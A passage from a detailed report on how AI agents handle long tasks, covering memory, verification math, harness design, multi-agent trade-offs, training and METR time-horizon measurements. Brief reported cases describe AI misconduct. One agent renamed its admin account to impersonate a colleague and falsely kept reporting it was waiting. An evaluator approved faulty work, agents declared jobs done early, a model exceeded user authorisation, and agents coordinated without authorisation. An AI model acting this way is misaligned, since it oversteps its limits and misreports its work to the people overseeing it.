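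The best evidence for this side is that agents have gone from tasks of seconds to tasks of many hours with weights that stay fixed while they work. The Kalamang test shows that a model can learn part of a skill from a book in its context. But context windows have not grown as Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI also reports that models in long chats can keep returning to their earlier mistakes until users prefer to start again, so a model may learn the wrong things from a complete record of its past work.

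Notes and long contexts already work well for remembering facts and the state of a project, and nothing suggests that a model needs to change its weights to remember a deadline. Patel's argument looks stronger for skills, though its support comes from small models and from comparisons between people. A better test would be to give two copies of a leading model the same months of work, with one keeping notes and the other updating its weights, and then compare them on the next month's tasks.

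The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. If text records tacit knowledge too poorly, Epoch AI suggests storing it in a learned key-value cache, which is what a Cartridge is.

### The assumption in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes that memory in text will not be enough. In the scenario, the leading company's model is training continuously in January 2027 and gets new weights every day. In March 2027, the company adds "neuralese recurrence and memory". The model feeds its internal lists of numbers back into its earlier layers, so it can reason at length and store its thoughts without putting them into words.

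Those dates are still some months away, and no leading model is publicly documented to have memory of this kind. The nearest thing in use is the fixed-size state of the hybrids, but it falls well short of the scenario because a hybrid computes its state from tokens that a person could read, and its reasoning still passes through text.

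## One agent coordinating tools over many steps

Better memory gives an agent more information, but the agent still has to act on it correctly, often hundreds of times in a row. Tools help by doing some of the work for the model. A model that adds up 400 invoices in its written reasoning can make a mistake on any of them, while a short script adds them all in one step. Tools also let the agent save the state of its work in files, which survive compaction. Most importantly, they return results that expose errors. If a test fails, the agent can fix the mistake before later steps depend on it. The p^n formula leaves out such repairs because it treats every mistake as final.

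### Checking and retrying

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and then runs a check that catches a share c of its errors. If the check finds an error, the agent tries once more, with the same chance of success. The probability that the step ends up right is

p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × p.

The first term covers steps the agent got right the first time, and the second covers mistakes it caught and fixed. The table shows how many steps an agent with p = 99% can take before its chance of success falls to one half.

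| Share of errors caught | Reliability per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.00% | 69 |
| 50% | 99.50% | 137 |
| 90% | 99.89% | 636 |
| 99% | 99.98% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising the share of errors caught from 90% to 99% adds about 2,850 steps, about five times the 567 added by raising it from 0% to 90%.

Real checks also raise false alarms. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the formula to include them:

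p′ = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r.

Here f is the share of correct steps that the check flags, b is the chance that a needless repair breaks a correct step, and r is the chance that the agent repairs a real error. If a check catches 90% of errors but also flags 2% of correct steps, and half of the needless repairs break a correct step, the agent in the table would manage only about 63 steps, fewer than with no check.

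Dastidar also measured these rates in a commercial system that edits spreadsheets. After each edit, a separate program recalculates the formulas, and a small model compares the results with the user's instructions. Over 397 tasks, the check flagged 8 of the 40 faulty spreadsheets and no correct ones, and the system repaired 6 of the 8, so c is 0.20 and r is 0.75. If every step of the 69-step agent had a check with these rates, the agent would reach 81 steps. The rates are for whole tasks, not single steps, and they come from the company that sells the system, but they suggest that a working check can be far from the ones in the lower half of the table.

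Who does the checking also matters. When the model that had written the spreadsheets made the comparison itself, the system rescued 2 tasks instead of 6. This result comes from a single run, but Chen and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

When a task has no outside check, an agent can generate several answers for each step and choose among them by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used this method to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system accepted an answer for each move once it had enough votes. After three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, and the system finished without an error. The result is evidence that an agent can carry out a long task without a long context.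 But very little office work is like this puzzle, where each move depends only on the current position and has one right answer, and software can tell exactly whether two answers match.

In theory, retrying failed steps adds few attempts when the error rate is low. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that with a perfect check and unlimited retries, a task of n steps takes n / (1 − ε) attempts on average, where ε is the error rate per attempt. A task of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate takes about 1,010 attempts. This assumes that every attempt is fresh and independent of the others.

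Agents often retry a task with the failed attempt still in their context. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that this makes the next attempt worse. A vendor's coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts left in context and calculates that they raise the error rate per step sevenfold.

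The calculation is weak evidence for that cause because Yang chose the size of the effect to match one number. Another agent in the same paper started afresh each time and still solved only 49.5% of problems within five attempts, when it would have solved 86.7% if the attempts were independent. Some problems are too hard for a given agent, however often it tries. Sinha and colleagues observed self-conditioning in a controlled experiment, which is a better reason to clear failed attempts from the context.

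### The parts of a long-running harness

The best-documented harnesses for long tasks come from software development, where programs can test much of the work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, failed to build a production-quality web app from a one-line request. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half finished. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the app already existed, and declare the job done.

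Anthropic addressed both problems with a first session that only prepares the ground. It creates:

- a feature list, which expands the request into testable requirements (more than 200 for a copy of Anthropic's own chat site), each with instructions for testing it and a field that starts as "failing";
- a progress file, where each session logs what it did;
- a git repository, which stores every saved version of the code;
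- a script that sets up the app's development environment.

*Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a website with notes on Anthropic's guidance, summarises what each later session does:

1. The agent reads the progress file and the git history.
2. It picks one feature and builds it completely.
3. It tests the feature in a browser.
4. It saves the new version in git and updates the feature's entry in the list.

The feature list is the agent's plan, and the job is done when every feature on it passes. The agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, a rule meant to keep it from finishing early by deleting requirements.

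Git provides the checkpoints, so if a session breaks the app, the next one can return to the last version that worked. A checkpoint cannot undo anything outside the files it covers, such as a sent email, and an agent that resumes from an old one may repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary payment software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the recipient can ignore duplicates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writes its request anew each time, so a key derived from the first request may not match the second.

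Long runs also have to survive crashes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores the log of a run separately from the harness and from the environment where the tools run. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. If the tool environment fails, the model receives an ordinary error message and can request a new environment.

One weakness of the 2025 design is that the agent grades its own work. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that gives this job to a separate evaluator. A planner first turns a short request into a full specification. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what "done" means. The evaluator then clicks through the running app as a user would and fails the stage if any score is below a fixed threshold. For one stage of building a video game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria.

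Given the same one-sentence request, a single agent produced a game maker whose games did not respond to the keyboard, while the full harness produced one with a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This was a single comparison, judged by the engineer who built the harness, and the planner had also made the project far more ambitious. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

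Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when its context seemed nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers had cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written handover notes. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineers dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, they also dropped the division into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The builder then worked coherently for over two hours on a music program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

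The evaluator still caught important gaps in that program. For example, the record button switched on and off, but the program didn't capture sound from the microphone. Anthropic's engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. This fits the formula, in which a check adds little if the agent rarely makes mistakes on a task of that length.

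### Tool sets that fill the context

To call a tool, a model needs a description of what the tool does and what inputs it takes. If an agent has 80 tools and each description takes 600 tokens, the descriptions fill 48,000 tokens before any work begins, almost a quarter of a 200,000-token window. Prompt caching makes the descriptions cheaper to resend, but they still take up space in the window.

Loading tools on demand avoids most of this. The harness shows the model a short list of available tools and adds a tool's full description only when the model requests it. *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* (Katz, O'Keefe and Yee, September 2026) describes how Cursor did this for its coding agent. Cursor began with outside tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software. Total tokens fell by 46.9% in sessions that used an MCP tool.

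Cursor then did the same for its own built-in tools, most of which an agent needs in fewer than 20% of conversations. At the start, the harness still describes the tools for reading, searching, editing and running commands. It also describes the tool for asking the user a question, because some models invented calls to it when the description was left out. The change cut the tokens used by tool descriptions at the start by 60%. Together with a shorter system prompt, better caching and other changes, it cut users' token costs by 7%. The saving was probably small because most of what an agent reads is code, tool results and earlier messages.

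Saved skills already load this way. According to AI Engineer's notes from its 2026 European conference, a skill's reference files and code can also stay out of the context until the agent needs them.

On-demand loading shortens the tool descriptions but not the results. To shorten those, the model can write code that calls the tools and returns only what it needs. If an agent fetches the 400 invoices one by one at 1,000 tokens each, it reads 400,000 tokens. A script can fetch them all, add them up and return only the total. Two models in the LOCA-bench experiment did better with this method. However, an agent that doesn't see the intermediate results may not notice that some invoices were in another currency. A well-written script would check for this and report any exceptions.

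### Training for long tool sequences

A good harness can only partly make up for a model having been trained on short tasks. Reinforcement learning becomes harder as tasks get longer, for two related reasons.

Rewards become sparse. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a task and training samples eight attempts, there is a 0.98^8 ≈ 85% chance that all eight fail. Training commonly compares each attempt with the group's average, so eight equal failures provide no training signal, possibly after many hours of computation.

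The second difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to success or failure. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at step 40 of 500. A single reward at the end marks all 500 actions as equally bad, including the 39 good ones before the mistake. Chen and colleagues find that researchers mostly respond by creating more frequent signals, such as scores for individual steps. They warn that tests based on the same assumptions about progress as the training scores may not reveal when those assumptions are wrong.

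In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. A judge model scores the resulting code against a detailed list of criteria, so the trained model earns partial reward for partial success.

KLong first learned from thousands of trajectories produced by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many were too long for its context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces. If the window held 300 steps, a 1,000-step trajectory could become steps 1–300, 251–550, 501–800 and 751–1,000. Each piece begins with the same opening section, in which the agent receives the task and reads the paper. The model therefore learns what to do at step 800 from a context like the one it would have after losing most of the earlier steps.

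Reinforcement learning came next, with time limits that rose from two hours to four and then six. The judge scored whatever code existed when time ran out. Training used the difference between the score of each piece of a trajectory and the average over all the pieces from several attempts at the task. Every action in a piece shared one score, so credit was assigned more finely than with a single reward for the whole run, but still coarsely.

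The table shows the results on PaperBench, the test for which the researchers designed the training.

| Stage of training | Score |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| After learning from split trajectories | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

KLong's final score was well above the 51.3 of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about ten times as many parameters, but below the 69.8 of its teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came from imitation training. After it, the model took an average of 733 turns per attempt instead of 115 and worked for 8.9 hours instead of 1.5, so it may have learned mainly to keep working. It is unclear whether longer time limits caused the later gains, because the model had also received more training by then.

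Little of the benefit from reinforcement learning carried over to other tasks. With it, KLong solved 62.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 60.8% without it. KLong also solved 8 of 48 problems in a hard set of terminal tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 on a security test, up from 15. Differences this small could be due to chance, at least on the first two tests.

Leading developers publish much less about how they train for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training specifically for this helped a model follow its instructions for longer. This suggests that training can reduce some of the forgetting that harnesses try to prevent.

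### How long runs go wrong

Checks help only if the agent acts on what they reveal. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first error behind each failure. That error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence.

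An example from a simulated software company shows how this happens. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for a reply. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting, although it had seen evidence of the mistake on screen. The agent exceeded its authority by renaming the account, then repeated a useless step because it never checked whether its plan still made sense.

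Outdated plans also limit the value of checkpoints. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. They think an independent judge, fixed task requirements and rechecking the agent's beliefs against the environment would have addressed most of the failures, but they did not test these remedies.

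The study has two important limits. A language model, Claude, annotated the records and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. The sample also contains only failures. A run in which an agent noticed an error and repaired it would usually have succeeded and been excluded, so the 88% does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

A harness can also present unfinished work as complete. In 26 of 58 runs in one of the collections, a model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This count comes from a simple text search and does not depend on Claude's judgement. No completion rule works if the harness treats a crash as a normal ending. KLong's agent tends to stop early, so its harness disables the tool for ending the task during the early part of a run.

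An agent that keeps trying carries the opposite risk of going beyond what its user authorised. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model built for long-running work had done this during limited internal use. The company said it paused access until it had added new tests and a monitor that reviews the whole run. Approving actions one at a time had not been enough, because each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

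## Dividing a task among several agents

Checks and restarts let one agent work for longer, but it still does everything in sequence, and every result passes through one context. Several agents can split the task instead. Each starts with a fresh context window, which contains fewer of the near-matches and old mistakes that lead models to make errors. The agents can also work at the same time, and one can check another's output without seeing the reasoning that produced it.

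Take the agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step for 500 steps. Alone, it ends up holding 1 million tokens and processes about 250 million without caching. If ten agents take 50 steps each, none of them holds more than 100,000 tokens, and together they process

10 × 2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 25.5 million tokens.

Real systems rarely save this much and usually use more tokens than one agent would, because the agents read the same material, repeat each other's work and exchange messages.

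Splitting a task among several agents doesn't by itself make success more likely. If all 500 steps have to be right and each agent has a 99% chance of getting a step right, the chance of success is 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%, whether one agent does all the steps or ten agents share them. Several agents do better only if shorter contexts make each step more reliable, if the agents catch each other's mistakes, or if the result is still useful when some parts fail.

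### Ways to organise the agents

Developers mostly use three arrangements:

- **A lead agent with sub-agents.** The lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the work, writes instructions for the sub-agents and combines what they return. The sub-agents usually don't communicate with each other.
- **Peers with a shared task list.** No agent is in charge. Each one picks a task, marks it as taken and saves its work where the others can see it.
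- **Planners, workers and reviewers.** Planners study the project and write tasks, workers carry them out, and reviewers decide whether the work is good enough.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent with sub-agents that answers research questions. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The system handles such a question as follows:

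1. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the harness cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens.
2. It divides the companies among sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, and tells each one what to find, which tools and sources to use and what format to return.
3. The sub-agents search in parallel and return only their findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and starts more sub-agents if something is missing.
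5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

This task divides well because each company's board can be looked up separately. A sub-agent can reduce dozens of web pages to a short list of names without losing anything the lead agent needs. The multi-agent system found the answer, while a single agent that searched one company after another did not.

Other tasks can't be usefully divided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, gives an example from PlanCraft, a planning test based on the video game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. When a lead agent divided this task, one sub-agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the wall. Only the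 third did anything necessary, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up a budget that the task needed.

### What division costs

Information gets lost when one agent hands work to another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

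I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary of a contract can't reveal more about the contract than the full text does, so an ideal reader of C always does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

Real models are not ideal readers, so a good summary may help a model that would overlook a clause in the full text. The inequality also assumes that both systems start with the same information, but sub-agents that search the web can bring in pages that a single agent would not have time to open.

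Agents can also make conflicting decisions. Suppose one agent builds the product pages of an online shop and stores prices in cents, while another builds a checkout that reads them as euros. Both parts pass their own tests, but the shop charges customers a hundred times too much. A single agent would probably have seen its earlier choice in its context. A lead agent can prevent the error by specifying the unit in both sets of instructions, but only if it foresees the problem.

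Vague instructions lead to duplicated work. When Anthropic's lead agent told its sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips and two others investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions of the system also started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers therefore added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact and more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

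A shared list does not always prevent duplication either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that built the same feature from the same starting code and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had coordinated without authorisation.

### Gains and losses by type of task

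In Anthropic's internal test of research questions, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40%, for example, would have risen to about 76%. Anthropic also reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

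The extra tokens may explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. However, the 90.2% gain came from a different test, and Anthropic reports no run in which a single agent was given as many tokens as the multi-agent system.

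Kim and colleagues covered more kinds of work, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four arrangements: independent agents whose answers the system simply joined, a lead agent with sub-agents, peers that debated until they agreed, and a hybrid with a lead agent and some communication between peers.

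The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change with each arrangement, both in per cent. A dash means the paper's text gives no separate figure.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Lead agent | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57 | +80.8 | +74.5 | +73.1 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11 | −1.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35 | +0.2 | +9.2 | – |
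| Software repair | 52.2 | −14.9 | −3.1 | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4 | +1.7 | −19.2 | – | – |
| Planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | −70.0 | −50.3 | −41.5 | −39.1 |

The change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and arrangements. Results improved on financial analysis because one agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. They worsened on PlanCraft because each step depends on the one before.

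Kim and colleagues gave every system the same maximum number of total iterations, so each agent in a team got fewer than an agent working alone. The multi-agent systems still used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The extra tokens could explain some of the gain in financial analysis, but not the losses in planning. Those losses may be partly due to dividing the iterations, because an agent with fewer iterations is less likely to finish a sequence of steps that it cannot share with other agents.

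Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Below that level, extra agents did not always help, as the terminal tasks show, though the researchers used only 20 tasks each for that benchmark and software repair. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting how well it will work.

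The study reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a system with a lead agent. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, but the multi-agent systems failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large a share of tasks as a single agent.

### One agent with the same budget

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, across four models and two sets of questions. They gave both kinds of system the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons. The questions required several linked facts, such as a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the single agent and three of the multi-agent designs.

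| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

With an allowance of 100 tokens, neither kind of system produced useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average, though debate and parallel roles averaged almost as high at 10,000. The models did not have to use their full allowance, and the single agent generally used less of it.

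When the researchers hid 70% of the tokens in the context or replaced them with random ones, agents working in sequence beat the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when the context was instead padded with irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. This gives some support to the idea that dividing a task helps a model that can't use its context well, but documents in real tasks are rarely this badly corrupted. The experiments also involved no tools, so they don't cover the searches in which Anthropic found its largest gains.

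An even simpler alternative to debate is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that many had compared debates with a single answer. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate appeared to help only because it included five attempts.

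Five votes are also far cheaper than a debate. The number of single answers that cost as many tokens as one debate is

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r,

where K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds and r the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. The second part counts the tokens agents spend reading each other's previous answers. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question,

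k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20.

The multi-agent systems in the audit averaged 4.2 percentage points lower than voting or other baselines with a matched budget. Most of this evidence concerns short questions with a definite answer, where votes are easy to count, but an agent can't take a majority vote on five different versions of a program.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also derives a condition for when a round of discussion does harm. Suppose each round corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. If a share p of the answers is right beforehand, the round lowers accuracy when

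p > a / (a + b).

With a = 30% and b = 10%, discussion helps agents that are right less than 75% of the time and harms those that are right more often. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues saw fewer gains where single agents already did well, although real values of a and b probably change from round to round.

Specialised roles did not help much in a test with more steps. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic search improved the prompts for both systems, using the same number of model calls for each. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. The team needed 32.2 calls per task and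 the single agent 18.0. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, perhaps because such a small model can't do much with separate roles, and a stronger model might use them better.

The main evidence in favor of using several agents comes from longer tasks. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that coordinated agents scored more than 25 points higher on PaperBench than a single agent limited to 100 iterations, with both using the same model, MiniMax 2.5. Raising the single agent's limit to 200 iterations changed its score only slightly. The study found a similar gap between coordinated and single agents on a test of building software libraries.

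The comparison limits iterations but not tokens, so the team of agents may have processed far more text than the single agent. Raising the limit also doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching it, as KLong did before its training. A single agent in a harness that made it continue would be a fairer baseline.

Some of the benefit of using several agents may come from their fresh contexts, even if they don't coordinate. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with repeated independent attempts. The long sessions improved faster at first but later fell behind, so several shorter sessions could achieve more with the same budget. A single agent can also get fresh contexts if its harness resets the context and keeps the work on disk.

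### Training a model to start its own sub-agents

Most lead agents delegate by following instructions in a prompt. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, instead used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). During this training, the lead agent can start sub-agents and give them tasks, but only the lead agent's weights change. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the lead agent treats their answers like the results of any other tool. This avoids having to work out whether the lead agent or one of its sub-agents caused a failure.

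The reward for each attempt has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × share of sub-tasks finished + quality of the result.

The first part rewards parallel work, because without it the lead agent tends to do everything itself. But rewarding parallel work alone would encourage it to start many pointless sub-agents, so the second part rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

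Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which approximates how long the user waits. For each stage, this number is the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the lead agent takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps, and one more step to write the answer. That makes 1 + 40 + 1 = 42 critical steps. If the lead agent divides the same 62 sub-agent steps into 20, 21 and 21, the total falls to 23. Starting more sub-agents lowers the total only if it reduces the number of steps the slowest one takes.

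The training tasks involve searching many sources or following several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within the step limit. The prompts do not include instructions to work in parallel. In Moonshot's tests of wide-ranging searches, sub-agents raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. Critical steps measure time rather than total work, so these results do not show that a group of agents is better for the same number of tokens.

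According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. If a run reached both limits, the sub-agents would average only 13 to 15 steps each. Such a system increases the total amount of work more than the length of any single chain of decisions.

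More sub-agents do not necessarily save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications together, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the total number of tokens kept rising as the group grew.

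### Large software projects

The largest public demonstrations have involved software, and the companies that make the tools have usually reported them. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The project took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and concentrated on the tests and the harness.

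The agents worked as peers and claimed tasks by adding files to a shared folder. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent had different files to debug. The agents could work in parallel again only because a person had found a new way to divide the task and a finished compiler already existed to compare theirs with.

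Carlini acknowledged that the compiler still needed GCC for part of the startup code on some processors and produced slower programs than GCC does with its optimisations switched off. Outside users found that it failed on a "hello world" program on some computers because it could not locate standard files. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to an early version by a strong team of undergraduates. He thought some of the design was meant more for passing tests than for general use.

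In January 2026, Cursor reported a larger experiment in which hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than 1 million lines of code. In earlier attempts, agents of equal status had reserved tasks through a shared file. They avoided difficult tasks and held their reservations for too long, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then split the agents into planners and workers and added a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue. It also tried an extra agent for quality control but removed it because it slowed everything down. Cursor did not say how much the browser cost, but it said its experiments used trillions of tokens.

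Outside developers who inspected the published code found that recent versions did not compile. They also pointed out that the browser relied on existing libraries for important parts, although Cursor had presented it as built from scratch. After Cursor repaired the build, Simon Willison got the browser running and found that it displayed pages legibly, with visible errors. One of the critics then directed a single agent to build a much simpler browser, which took about three days and had about 20,000 lines of code. The million lines are therefore a poor measure of how much the larger group achieved.

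Translating a finished program is easier to divide than designing a new one, because the old code defines how the parts fit together. One example is Jarred Sumner's port (July 2026) of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun's existing tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they can check either version. A port can therefore succeed even if the agents are poor at agreeing on a design. Anthropic bought Sumner's company in December 2025, so his account of the port is not an independent assessment of what AI agents can do.

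## Measured progress in the length of tasks AI completes

METR's time horizons are the best-known record of AI progress on long tasks. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take humans. Time horizons grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The newest values are the least certain, and AI companies' data on their own staff's work suggest that the tasks agents reliably finish in practice are much shorter than these time horizons.

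### METR's values from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, after METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows five of those models and two later ones. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's results page.

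| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
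| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

METR calculates from this series that the horizon has doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024. These rates lead to very different predictions. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the best model ten months later would have a horizon of about 35 hours at the slowest rate, 59 at the middle rate and 124 at the fastest.

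In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be around 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. In March, Cotra revised her guess to over 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also switched to new evaluation software at the same time but found that this had little effect.

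### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, the strongest models were failing too few of METR's tasks for METR to measure the limits of their abilities. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the last addition before it changed the tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours on the old suite unreliable.

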